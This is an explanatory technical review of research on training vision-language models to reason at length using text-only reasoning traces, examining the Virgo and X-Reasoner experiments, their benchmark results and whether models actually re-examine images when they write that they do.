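# Teaching vision-language models slow thinking with text-only reasoning traces

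## How a vision-language model works and what slow thinking adds

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, so it can take images and text as input and answer in text. Since 2025, researchers have found that extra text-only training on long solutions to mathematics and science problems can improve such a model's performance on questions about charts, diagrams and geometry figures. After this training, the model also interrupts its own answers with phrases such as "wait, let me check". It is an open question whether the model ever goes back to the image during these checks or only goes over what it has already written.

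### From image to answer

Most of these models have three parts. The image encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The connector, a small network, converts those vectors into the form that the language model takes as input. The language model itself, here called the language backbone, then produces every word of the answer. The vectors that leave the connector are the visual tokens, and they stand for the image from that point on. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gives the whole path in two short formulas:

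Z = P(E(x))

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E the encoder, P the connector, Z the set of visual tokens, q the question, emb(q) its word vectors, f the backbone and a the answer. The square brackets join the visual tokens and the question, in that order, into a single sequence. The backbone has no separate channel for vision. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that many of the experiments use, where the patch vectors enter the context like any other token embedding. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) call the encoder and connector together a "visual tokenizer", and theirs turns one image into 576 tokens.

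In Qwen3-VL, built by Alibaba's Qwen team, the encoder has about 400 million parameters by default, while the backbones range from 2 billion to 235 billion (Qwen, 2025). The connector has two layers and merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring features into one visual token, so some fine detail may already be lost before the backbone starts. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder, passes them through separate connectors and adds them inside the first three layers of the backbone. Qwen first trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar data, then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens, a mixture of text and images. By the time anyone fine-tunes such a model on text alone, its backbone has already been trained extensively to interpret visual tokens.

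Some models don't follow the three-part design. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) studies models without an encoder, in which a single linear layer feeds patches of 32 by 32 pixels straight into the language model.

Inside the backbone, information moves between positions by attention. At each layer every position computes a query, a key and a value from its current vector. When the model is about to write the word after position t, it compares the query at t with the key at every position i up to that point:

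weight(t, i) = exp(query(t) · key(i) / √d) / Σⱼ exp(query(t) · key(j) / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and j runs over the same positions as i. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. Because the weights sum to one, the image competes for attention with everything else in the sequence. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, divide the total into attention to the visual tokens, to the written prompt and to the words generated so far, and the last of these groups grows with every word. (Another measure from 2026, the Visual Attention Score, divides attention to the visual tokens by attention to the system prompt.) The matrices that compute queries, keys and values are the same for visual tokens and for words, which turns out to be the main reason why training on text can affect vision at all.

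### Training on long traces

Slow thinking means writing a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, with checks and corrections before the final answer. The usual way to teach it is distillation, in which a stronger reasoning model writes traces and a weaker model learns to reproduce them. In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 114,000 mathematics, coding and science questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where q is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the trace and answer. The loss is larger when the model assigns less probability to each of these tokens. Trainers typically count the loss only on the tokens of the response, according to *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often follows, in which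 case the fine-tuning stage is called a cold start. The model samples several responses to a question whose answer is known, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces accounts for most of the increase in response length. Liu and colleagues measured an average response of 122 words before training, 946 after fine-tuning, and 977 after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the average was only 232 words.

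Neither training stage evaluates the model's checks themselves. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the next word of someone else's trace, and reinforcement learning scores the final answer. When the training data contains no images, every "let me check" refers to text, either an earlier step or the problem statement. A habit of returning to the problem statement could in principle carry over to images, since the visual tokens sit in the same part of the input, but a habit of rechecking its own algebra would just lead the model to do more algebra.

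### Which weights text-only training can change

Training adjusts each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. Write θ for the weights of the connector. They can affect the loss only through the visual tokens, so their gradient is

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂Z) · (∂Z/∂θ)

and the encoder's weights, one step further back, depend on the same first factor. A text-only example has no image x and therefore no Z. The sequence that enters the backbone consists of word vectors from end to end, the loss is a function of the backbone's weights alone, and the gradient for the encoder and the connector is zero.

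This holds even when the training settings list those parts as trainable. *Virgo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) froze the encoder and trained the connector along with the backbone, but its text-only traces provided no training signal for the connector. *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made the encoder trainable too, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ against 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the rest of the model, but that setting had no effect in the text-only runs. Weight decay, an optimiser setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step, can still change unused parts slightly, but it carries no information from the training data. Once a batch includes even a few images, the argument no longer applies, so a result from mixed data cannot count as a result of text-only training.

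The backbone therefore receives nearly the same visual tokens for a picture before and after text-only training, so any rise in the score on image questions comes from changes in the backbone. It may reason better from the same description of the image. It may also use the visual tokens differently, because training on text changes the query, key and value matrices that also process the image. The training never tests this second effect on an image, so it could as easily do harm as good. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* instead trains only the connector and keeps the encoder and backbone fixed.

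### What looking again can mean

An ordinary vision-language model runs its encoder on an image once, before generating the first word of the answer. The backbone stores the keys and values of every visual token at every layer in the key-value cache, and the model doesn't use the pixels again. It therefore takes in no new visual information while answering, unlike a person who looks at a chart a second time. For each new word, the backbone computes a new query and compares it with the same stored visual keys it used for earlier queries.

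The model can still take a limited second look at the image, because a later query can retrieve information from the visual tokens that an earlier query missed. It cannot recover a detail, such as a thin gridline, that the encoder or the connector lost. There is some reason to expect later queries to be useful. In the layout that Sammani and Deligiannis describe, the image comes before the question and attention in the backbone runs only backwards, so the model computes the stored visual tokens before it processes the question. Any selection that depends on the question has to happen afterwards, through attention.

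Visual information can also reach later words indirectly. The words of the question come after the image, so their stored vectors can include visual information, and a later word can get it from those vectors without attending to the visual tokens at all.

Some other systems supply visual input again during reasoning. *VisRef* (2026) selects relevant visual tokens and reinserts them at each step, on the grounds that the model attends less to the originals as the text grows. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, could crop an image and zoom in, which produces new visual input. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues show o3 an image with the key detail hidden behind a mosaic. o3 zooms in on the spot, finds too little there and declines to answer. Text-only training adds neither ability, so a model that has learned to write "let me look again" still has the same cache and the same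 single way of consulting it.

### One chart question, four different things

Jin and colleagues divide the reflections in written traces into two kinds: visual reflection, in which the model doubts or reconsiders what it saw ("Let me double-check the image"), and verbal reflection, in which it questions its own reasoning ("Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong"). They had another model, GPT-4.1, label the text of the traces. The labels therefore describe only what was written, and a model can write that it is checking the image without doing so. It is safer to call the first kind stated visual reflection and to reserve the term re-examination of the image for a later reasoning step that draws on the visual tokens again, regardless of the wording.

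In an invented example, a bar chart shows that a shop sold 55 umbrellas in April and 35 in May, and the question asks how far sales fell. The correct answer is 20. The model begins its trace by writing that sales were 55 in April and 45 in May, and that they fell by 15. It has misread the May bar and then subtracted incorrectly, since 55 minus 45 is 10.

Suppose the trace continues, "Wait, 55 minus 45 is 10." This verbal reflection corrects the arithmetic, but the answer is still wrong because the model misread the chart.

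Suppose the model's next line is "Let me look at the chart again. Yes, May is 45." This is stated visual reflection, but the text doesn't show whether the model re-examined the chart. The model may have misread the visual tokens for the May bar in the same way as before, or it may have copied "45" from its own opening line. Only a measurement or an intervention inside the model can distinguish the two cases.

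Suppose instead that the model never mentions the chart again and ends with "55 minus 35 is 20". Nothing earlier in its response gives the 35. Unless the model made a lucky guess, it got the number from the image, which means it re-examined the image without saying so.

Under the single-reading hypothesis, this last case does not occur, because the model puts the image into words once, early on, and then reasons only over those words. It would therefore never recover from a misreading, and the umbrella trace would end at 10 however often the model wrote that it was looking again. Benchmark scores could still rise, since many questions need one adequate description of a figure followed by long, careful reasoning.

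It also predicts that removing the image after the early description should change little. Sammani and Deligiannis tested this by deleting all visual tokens from the cache partway through the answer. In most of their comparisons, accuracy fell only slightly once about 200 tokens of text were in place. This result is consistent with single reading but doesn't quite establish it. Deletion leaves the vectors of the question's words intact, including anything they have absorbed from the image, so a model could stay accurate by relying on visual information that it never put into words. Their answers also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which is short for slow thinking.

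A model can also write checks that accomplish nothing. Liu and colleagues found that after one round of fine-tuning on long traces, about 17% of responses on two medical text benchmarks never ended, often because the model kept writing that it would "re-think" or "double-check". Those questions had no image to re-examine. The phrases had become a habit of style, which is a reason to give them little weight as evidence of rechecking when an image is present.

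### Earlier transfers from text to vision

Two results from 2024 had already made it plausible that a skill learned in text could carry over to vision. In *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could handle long videos, for which there was little training data. They trained the language model Qwen2-7B on 900 million tokens of long text until it could work with inputs of 224,000 tokens. They then attached an encoder and connector, using ordinary image data and no video. To test the resulting model, LongVA, they hid a single odd frame in hours of footage and asked a question about it. LongVA answered almost perfectly with up to 2,000 frames, at 144 visual tokens each, while a comparison model failed beyond about 200 frames, roughly the limit of its own language model. The benefit was smaller on Video-MME, a broader video benchmark,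 where LongVA scored 51.8 with 32 frames, 52.6 with 128, and 51.8 with 384.

A few months later, *Visual Context Window Extension* (2024) disputed the claim that visual tokens inherit the language model's context length. It argued that a model trained on short visual sequences cannot extend them directly to the backbone's full length, and that the two limits need separate treatment. LongVA is also an imperfect precedent because its text training came before the backbone was trained on images, so the later image training could adapt to whatever the text training had changed. When a finished vision-language model is trained only on text, no image training follows to make that adjustment.

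Li and colleagues investigated why video models do badly on simple questions about time, such as which of two events came first, and which part of the model was responsible. Small classifiers trained on the visual tokens usually told the sequences apart with more than 90% accuracy, so the tokens contained the necessary information. The language-model backbones still got many of the questions wrong when given detailed written captions in place of the video. The researchers therefore wrote questions about the order and change of events in series of captions, and trained LongVA on 22,000 of these with no images or video. Its accuracy on TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding in video, rose from 55.9 to 61.2.

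The gain was uneven. Scores rose from 54.3 to 65.9 on questions about the order of events and from 51.7 to 68.1 on those about changing attributes, but fell from 92.3 to 90.8 on recognition of actions. One of the four kinds of training question lowered the average to 41.0 when used alone. For two further benchmarks, the researchers mixed in twice as much of LongVA's original image training data to preserve its perception, so those gains don't measure the effect of text alone.

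The training data in this experiment were plain questions and answers with no long traces, so longer written reasoning is unlikely to explain the higher score. More probably, the backbone had become better at using visual tokens that were already adequate. If so, training on text can change how a model handles visual input as well as how it reasons about a description. Du and colleagues then tried a different kind of text, long traces full of second thoughts, on a model that had already finished its training with images.

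## The Virgo experiment with 5,000 text-only traces

Du and colleagues published the Virgo experiment in January 2025. They tested whether slow thinking learned from text would carry over to questions about images, and whether it would match slow thinking learned from traces about images. It clearly seemed to carry over. After training on text alone, their larger model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with figures, rose from 11.2 to 29.9. They also concluded that text traces work even better than visual ones, but this conclusion is much less secure.

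### The text traces

The traces came from an earlier project by the same team, *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to reproduce the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 in a text-only model. The team couldn't use o1 as a teacher because it shows users only a summary of its reasoning, so they gave problems to two other reasoning models released in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-preview. They sampled several responses to each problem and automatically labelled each response by whether it reached the correct answer.

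Min and colleagues favoured difficult problems. The mathematics came largely from olympiads and from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The coding problems were rated "Hard" on the LeetCode website, and the rest were riddles and science questions, some of which came from college entrance examinations. The team then removed duplicates, repetitive text and responses that mixed English with Chinese. They also dropped relatively short traces because they had noticed that longer ones tended to give better results. Each response in the final set has a thought section followed by a worked solution.

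Training on 3,900 of these traces had already raised the score of a text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 13.3 to 46.7 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A separate run without any science, coding or puzzle traces still raised its score on GPQA, a test of biology, physics and chemistry, from 43.4 to 53.0. Min and colleagues concluded that language models are already capable of long-form thinking, and that a small number of examples is enough to bring it out in many subjects. Virgo extends this idea to images.

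Du and colleagues used about 5,000 of the traces, of which 3,700 were about mathematics, 900 about science, 200 about code and 100 about puzzles.

### Training and the comparison sets

Du and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, but also trained the 7-billion-parameter version to see whether size mattered. They trained the 72B model for ten passes through the data and kept the version from the fifth, which they chose by performance on a development set. With 128 traces per batch, five passes come to only about 195 weight updates. They froze the image encoder and used no reinforcement learning, since they wanted to test simple imitation.

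For comparison, they assembled questions with images from eight public datasets. Four cover geometry, three cover tables and charts, and one, CLEVR, shows scenes of simple objects. Together they supplied 4,162 questions. Two different teachers wrote traces for them:

- QVQ-72B-preview, a slow-thinking vision-language model that Qwen had built on the same Qwen2-VL-72B, supplied 6,600 traces.
- Virgo itself supplied another 7,000. Du and colleagues first trained the 72B model on the text traces, had it answer the image questions, and then trained the original model on those answers. They call this self-distillation.

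In both cases they kept only questions that the teacher answered correctly within a reasonable number of attempts. Another run combined the 5,000 text traces with the 7,000 self-distilled ones.

The self-distilled traces are about images, but their teacher had learned slow thinking from text, so only the QVQ traces are a visual alternative independent of the text set. Training on the visual traces could also change the connector, which training on the text traces could not.

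### Results at two model sizes

Du and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks. MathVerse and MathVision contain mathematics problems with figures, and those in MathVision come from competitions. OlympiadBench contains both mathematics and physics problems. MMMU covers 30 university subjects and tests subject knowledge more than long reasoning. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

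| Model and training data | MathVerse | MathVision | OlympiadBench | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL-72B**, no further training | 41.3 | 26.1 | 11.2 | 64.5 | 35.78 |
| Text traces | 48.4 | 38.8 | 29.9 | 64.6 | 45.43 |
| Visual traces from QVQ | 37.6 | 37.7 | 25.0 | 62.6 | 40.73 |
| Self-distilled visual traces | 47.4 | 35.0 | 27.2 | 65.8 | 43.85 |
| Text and self-distilled traces | 48.1 | 38.6 | 28.5 | 65.0 | 45.05 |
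| **Qwen2-VL-7B**, no further training | 24.6 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 54.1 | 25.08 |
| Text traces | 32.2 | 24.3 | 9.8 | 47.1 | 28.35 |
| Visual traces from QVQ | 29.2 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 48.3 | 26.75 |
| Self-distilled visual traces | 37.5 | 23.1 | 10.3 | 50.7 | 30.40 |
| Text and self-distilled traces | 36.7 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 46.7 | 29.40 |
| **QVQ-72B-preview**, for comparison | 41.5 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 66.0 | 42.83 |

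Text-only training raised the 72B model's scores by 12.7 points on MathVision and 18.7 on OlympiadBench, and gave it a higher average than QVQ. Its MathVision score was slightly above the 38.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest commercial models. Its MMMU score barely changed. Du and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to differences in difficulty, because Virgo generally improved most on the benchmarks where it wrote longer traces.

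They found a similar pattern inside MMMU, whose questions carry difficulty labels.

| Model and training data | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B, no further training | 74.58 | 62.26 | 50.28 | 64.5 |
| Text traces | 72.88 | 62.97 | 54.70 | 64.6 |
| Text and self-distilled traces | 74.58 | 61.79 | 56.91 | 65.0 |
| QVQ-72B-preview, for comparison | 76.95 | 65.80 | 48.62 | 66.0 |

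These percentages are consistent with a test of 295 easy, 424 medium and 181 hard questions. If those counts are right, the model answered eight more hard questions and three more medium ones correctly after text-only training, but five fewer easy ones. This agrees with the authors' view that long reasoning helps on hard questions and can do harm on simple ones, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

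By the same count, the untrained model answered 575 of 900 questions correctly, or 63.9%, but the table gives its overall score as 64.5. That score and the model's 11.2 on OlympiadBench are identical to the figures Qwen published, according to the copy of Qwen's results on OpenRouter's *Qwen* page for QVQ. Du and colleagues probably took both baselines from Qwen instead of measuring them.

This hardly matters for MMMU, but it might for OlympiadBench. Du and colleagues measured a score of 27.9 for QVQ there, whereas Qwen had reported 20.4. If their procedure also gives other models higher scores, the untrained model would have scored above 11.2 and the true gain would be smaller than 18.7 points. The MathVision baseline differs slightly from Qwen's figure (26.1 against 25.9), so the team may well have measured it themselves, and the gain on that benchmark looks more reliable.

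The smaller model benefited less. Text-only training raised its three mathematics and physics scores by 4.5 to 8.0 points, but its MMMU score fell from 54.1 to 47.1. Du and colleagues suggest that a small model is worse at managing a long chain of thought, especially on questions that don't need one. Every kind of trace lowered the MMMU score, but the self-distilled visual traces lowered it least.

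Those visual traces also gave the 7B model its best average, 30.40 against 28.35 for text, and Du and colleagues concluded that visual traces suit small models better. But the 7B model may have scored higher because it was learning from a much larger model of the same family rather than from itself. As they describe the procedure, the 72B version of Virgo wrote the self-distilled traces.

### Number and length of traces

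Du and colleagues varied the text traces in two further experiments. In one, they trained both models on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 traces. In the other, they trained the 7B model on traces from a single range of token lengths.

| Model and text traces | MathVerse | MathVision | OlympiadBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **72B**, none | 41.3 | 26.1 | 11.2 | 64.5 |
| 1,000 traces | 42.5 | 39.5 | 26.2 | 61.8 |
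| 3,000 traces | 44.4 | 40.5 | 26.4 | 58.2 |
| 5,000 traces | 48.4 | 38.8 | 29.9 | 64.7 |
| **7B**, none | 24.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 54.1 |
| 1,000 traces | 22.5 | 23.7 | 8.6 | 42.8 |
| 3,000 traces | 30.2 | 24.9 | 9.6 | 44.6 |
| 5,000 traces | 31.9 | 24.6 | 9.2 | 47.1 |
| Up to 2,000 tokens | 28.1 | 22.1 | 8.8 | 41.9 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | 33.6 | 24.4 | 9.1 | 48.0 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 tokens | 24.8 | 24.9 | 8.3 | 39.8 |

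Most of the gain on the harder benchmarks came from the first 1,000 traces. At 72B, they produced all of the MathVision gain and about four fifths of the OlympiadBench gain, while the remaining 4,000 mainly helped on MathVerse. A model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 1,000 examples, so the result fits better with Min and colleagues' view that the training brings out an existing ability, or at least gets the model to write more before it answers.

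Du and colleagues say the MMMU score fell at first and then gradually recovered as they added traces. This is true of the 7B model, but the 72B model did worst with 3,000 traces and then gained 6.5 points with 5,000. Such a large swing suggests that single training runs are not very stable, and makes differences of one or two points between datasets hard to interpret.

Medium-length traces worked best, raising the 7B model's average over the four benchmarks from 24.8 to 28.8. The longest traces lowered it to 24.5. Du and colleagues point out that even on OlympiadBench the model's responses averaged fewer than 4,000 tokens, so the longest traces may have taught it to write more than visual questions require. They also found that mathematics dominates the longest group, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of subject.

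Some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables. The text gives Virgo 38.4 on MathVision and 29.3 on OlympiadBench, but the main table has 38.8 and 29.9. The text also reports that going from 1,000 to 5,000 traces raised MathVision scores by an average of 7.7 points across the two models. In the table, MathVision scores fell by 0.7 points for the 72B model and rose by 0.9 for the 7B model. The 7.7 figure fits MathVerse, where the gains were 5.9 and 9.4. The untrained 7B model's scores also vary slightly between tables, such as 16.3 and 15.6 on MathVision. These discrepancies may be left over from an earlier round of testing. They don't overturn the main result, but some are nearly as large as the gaps between the competing datasets.

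### Whether text traces are better than visual ones

At 72B, the text traces gave the best average, 1.6 points above the self-distilled visual traces and 4.7 above the visual traces from QVQ. Du and colleagues write in their abstract that text traces seem to be "even more effective than visual reasoning data" for bringing out slow thinking. But the datasets differ in much more than the presence of images, and we can't tell from the experiment which difference was responsible.

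The text and visual sets differ in the difficulty of their problems. The text set draws heavily on olympiad mathematics, while the visual set includes questions about reading charts and recognising simple objects. Du and colleagues read through the visual traces and found that many of the questions were not very complex and relied more on perception than on reasoning. Difficulty matters even when every trace is text. When Min and colleagues left the hardest mathematics problems out of their mixture, their model's average on three text benchmarks fell from 62.0 to 56.8.

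Du and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of the visual questions mattered and found that it made little difference. They discarded questions that the untrained model already answered correctly, then had Virgo attempt each of the others five times. They classed questions with four or five correct attempts as medium and those with two or three as hard. They separately combined the medium group, the hard group, and a third group chosen at random with the 5,000 text traces, and trained the 72B model on each mixture. The three average scores were all between 44.8 and 45.1.

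This was a weak test because the text traces alone had already given 45.4, which may have left little for visual traces to add. The hard questions were also not especially hard, because the category excluded any that Virgo solved fewer than two times in five. The medium group's scores on all four benchmarks are identical to those for text and self-distilled traces in the main table, which suggests that the main visual set consisted of questions Virgo could nearly always solve.

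The two sets may also differ in how the researchers selected for length. Min and colleagues removed short traces from the text set. But *LongPerceptualThoughts* (2025), which reuses the visual set that Virgo's team released, describes that set as containing the shortest correct response out of five for each question. The released set has 14,540 examples, about twice the number in the main table, so it may not be exactly the same data. It was also the only version publicly available at the time, so later studies' results with "Virgo data" may refer to the visual traces and not the 5,000 text ones.

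Qwen warned in its notes on QVQ, the teacher model, that it could get stuck in circular reasoning and might gradually lose focus on the image over several steps and start to hallucinate. A student that imitates such traces could easily pick up the same faults. QVQ averaged 42.8 in Du and colleagues' tests, and the 72B model trained on its traces averaged 40.7. On MathVerse, that model did worse than it had before this training. The poor result may reflect QVQ's weaknesses more than a problem with visual traces in general.

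A later experiment shows how much the teacher can matter. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 1,000 text questions with traces from two teachers. DeepSeek-R1's traces raised the average over five image benchmarks from 50.3 to 52.5, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's lowered it to 48.7. Both sets of traces were text-only and made the model write far longer answers. The 3.8-point gap is more than twice the gap between text and self-distilled visual traces in Virgo, though the models and benchmarks differ. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found that the teacher also matters when all the traces are visual, with a 3B model learning somewhat more from a 32B teacher than from a 7B one.

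Difficulty and modality are also confounded in other datasets. According to *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), traces in Vision-R1, a popular visual set, average 822 tokens, and 96% of its problems pass a check on whether a model can solve them. DeepMath, a text set, has traces ten times as long and a pass rate of 75%. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that text sets gave better results than visual ones and took these pass rates as a sign that the visual sets were too simple. *Empowering Lightweight MLLMs with Reasoning via Long CoT SFT* (2025) also acknowledges that text's advantage in its own experiments may partly come from a shortage of good visual data. The shortage arose because researchers could copy traces from very strong language models, but as late as October 2025 they had no equally strong vision-language model with openly available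 traces.

A fair comparison would use the same problems in two forms, one with a figure and one with the figure described in words, and have the same teacher write traces of similar length for both. It would also check that the visual problems needed their images. Qwen filtered the cold-start data for Qwen3-VL this way, discarding any visual mathematics problem that a text model could solve without the picture. Du and colleagues describe no such check, so some of their visual traces may have been text reasoning about problems that didn't need the image.

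In practical terms, the Virgo results support choosing the text traces available in early 2025 over the visual ones for training a large model. The ranking was reversed at 7B, and the results don't establish that text is a better medium than images for teaching slow thinking.

### What Virgo shows about the language backbone

Du and colleagues also conclude that slow thinking is "fundamentally associated with the language model component" and can be transferred from there to other kinds of input. Part of this follows directly from the experiment. Only the backbone could learn from the text traces, so changing the backbone was enough to make the model reason at length about images and score higher on three of the four benchmarks.

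"Fundamentally" goes further, implying that the encoder and connector contribute little to slow thinking, which the experiment wasn't designed to test. Du and colleagues mention that updating the encoder on the visual traces brought no substantial improvement, but they give no figures, and a few thousand fairly easy questions would be a poor test anyway. They also didn't try training the connector alone. To some extent the claim is true of any such model, because the backbone generates every word of the answer.

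More importantly for the question of re-examination, higher scores don't show whether the backbone reasons better from the same description of a figure or gets more out of the visual tokens. One example in the paper fits either explanation. The question shows three semicircles on a graph, each labelled with its formula, and asks for the total area under them. The untrained model got the centres of the circles wrong and answered 18π. Virgo first described the graph in detail, including the range of each axis and the three labels, and then worked out the correct answer, 7π.

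Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the training improved both the model's ability to describe images and its ability to reflect. The description is fuller, but a model that writes more will tend to put more of the image into words whether or not it sees any better, and much of the necessary information was printed on the graph as text. When Virgo double-checked itself, it returned to the wording of the question and the method of calculation and did not mention the graph again. This fits the single-reading hypothesis, although a model that had read the graph correctly had no need to look at it a second time. A case in which the first reading is wrong is a better test. In the one such case that Du and colleagues present, a graph of unemployment figures, Virgo reconsidered its conclusion but never the numbers it had misread.

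## Later training comparisons with more text, reinforcement learning and mixed data

Virgo was trained on 5,000 text traces by imitation alone. During 2025, other groups used up to 400 times as many traces, added reinforcement learning, or introduced images at a later stage. Text-only training raised scores on image benchmarks in nearly all of these recipes, so the transfer from text to images doesn't depend on the details of Virgo. It is still unclear whether text works better than images as training data, because the studies that compare them directly used harder problems for text than for images.

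### X-Reasoner, trained on text from start to finish

Liu and colleagues trained X-Reasoner on text alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their 114,000 traces, then continued with reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics questions. Fine-tuning took 64 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 1,800.

Each training stage was evaluated separately and in combination. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, MMLU-Pro is a text-only test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the NEJM Image Challenge asks for diagnoses from medical images.

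| Text-only training | MMMU-Pro (images) | NEJM Image Challenge (images) | MMLU-Pro (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 41.8 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 40.4 | 45.0 | 50.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 42.5 | 45.7 | 53.3 |

On MMMU-Pro, combining fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave almost the sum of their separate gains. Reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning alone, with responses a quarter as long. The comparison between the two methods is not fair, because the fine-tuning data covered mathematics, coding and science while the reinforcement learning used only mathematics. Liu and colleagues also ran both methods on the same set of medical questions and again found the combination best.

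The researchers also tested whether the traces themselves mattered. They trained a control model on the same questions but with only the final answers, so the amount and difficulty of the data were equal. During testing, they prompted the control model for direct answers and the trace-trained model for step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
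|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (text) | 39.5 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| MedQA (medical text) | 49.3 | 52.1 | 50.5 | 55.2 |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 34.6 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| MMMU-Pro, health questions (images) | 28.1 | 30.2 | 34.3 | 37.9 |

Training with traces gave the larger gain on every test. On MMMU-Pro, the gain was 2.1 points with traces and 1.4 without, a difference of about 12 of the test's 1,730 questions. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step added 3.7 points, more than either kind of training. On this benchmark, then, much of the benefit of reasoning did not require training on long traces, and some of the benefit of text training did not depend on traces.

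The subject of the text also made a difference. Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning separately on text-only mathematics questions and text-only medical questions.

| Text used for reinforcement learning | Medical text (MMLU-Pro-Health) | Medical images (OmniMedVQA) | Mathematics text (GSM8K) | Mathematics images (MathVision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 57.4 | 86.0 | 24.7 |
| Mathematics | 50.7 | 58.4 | 88.8 | 28.1 |
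| Medicine | 53.6 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 26.2 |

They call mathematics an "anchor domain" because training on it helped with medicine, while training on medicine didn't reliably help with mathematics. This difference comes mostly from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that the untrained model already answered well. On the two image benchmarks, each kind of text helped with both subjects. Medical training added 1.5 points on MathVision without lengthening the responses, which averaged 293 words before and after. Mathematics training roughly doubled their average length, to 580 words.

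The finished model also compared well with models of similar size that had trained on visual reasoning data. X-Reasoner scored 43.0 on MMMU-Pro, against 40.7 for MAmmoTH-VL2, and 29.6 on MathVision, against 29.9 for R1-Onevision. Liu and colleagues infer that text-only training probably teaches a model most of what it needs for multimodal reasoning. The comparison is weak support for this, because the finished models also differ in the amount of data, its difficulty and the teacher. X-Reasoner's improvement over the model it was trained from is stronger evidence, and part of that improvement remained after a control for questions that don't need the image.

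### Endless thinking

Fine-tuning on long traces also caused one model to leave about 17% of its responses unfinished. The model had trained on medical questions, with traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by inserting the marker that ends the thinking section once a response reaches a set length, so the model has to answer based on what it has written so far.

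| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with forced exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.5 | 56.0 | 61.9 |
| MMLU-Pro-Health | 47.8 | 49.0 | 54.2 |

The share of endless responses fell to 0.1% or less. On MMLU-Pro-Health, the forced exit accounts for 5.2 points of the procedure's 6.4-point gain, so without it the training would have appeared to add only 1.2 points. Assuming the unfinished responses had all been counted as wrong, the model got about a third of them right once it had to stop. In those cases, it could already have given the correct answer but had kept checking instead.

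The share of responses that ran past the length limit also fell during reinforcement learning, presumably because a response that never reaches an answer earns no reward. Neither test shows how often responses run past the limit when the problem includes an image.

Liu and colleagues kept the forced exit in their main evaluations and set the limit at 4,096 tokens, which is ample for a multiple-choice question about a chart but may be too short for a competition problem.

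### A text-only teacher during reinforcement learning

*VOLD* (Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with detailed feedback from a teacher model. The student is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the teacher is Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model.

In the first stage, the teacher writes traces for a broad set of reasoning problems, and the student learns to reproduce them while its image encoder stays frozen. In the second, the student writes its own responses to text problems. Each response earns a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer, and the teacher also computes, at every position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. The loss is

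L = L_RL + β · E[(1 − r) · Σₜ D(teacher(· | hₜ), student(· | hₜ))]

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, r is the reward, hₜ is the problem together with everything the student has written up to step t, and D measures how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token are. The constant β sets the weight of the teacher's feedback. The factor 1 − r switches this feedback off for correct responses, so that the student can keep a method that works even if the teacher would have used another.

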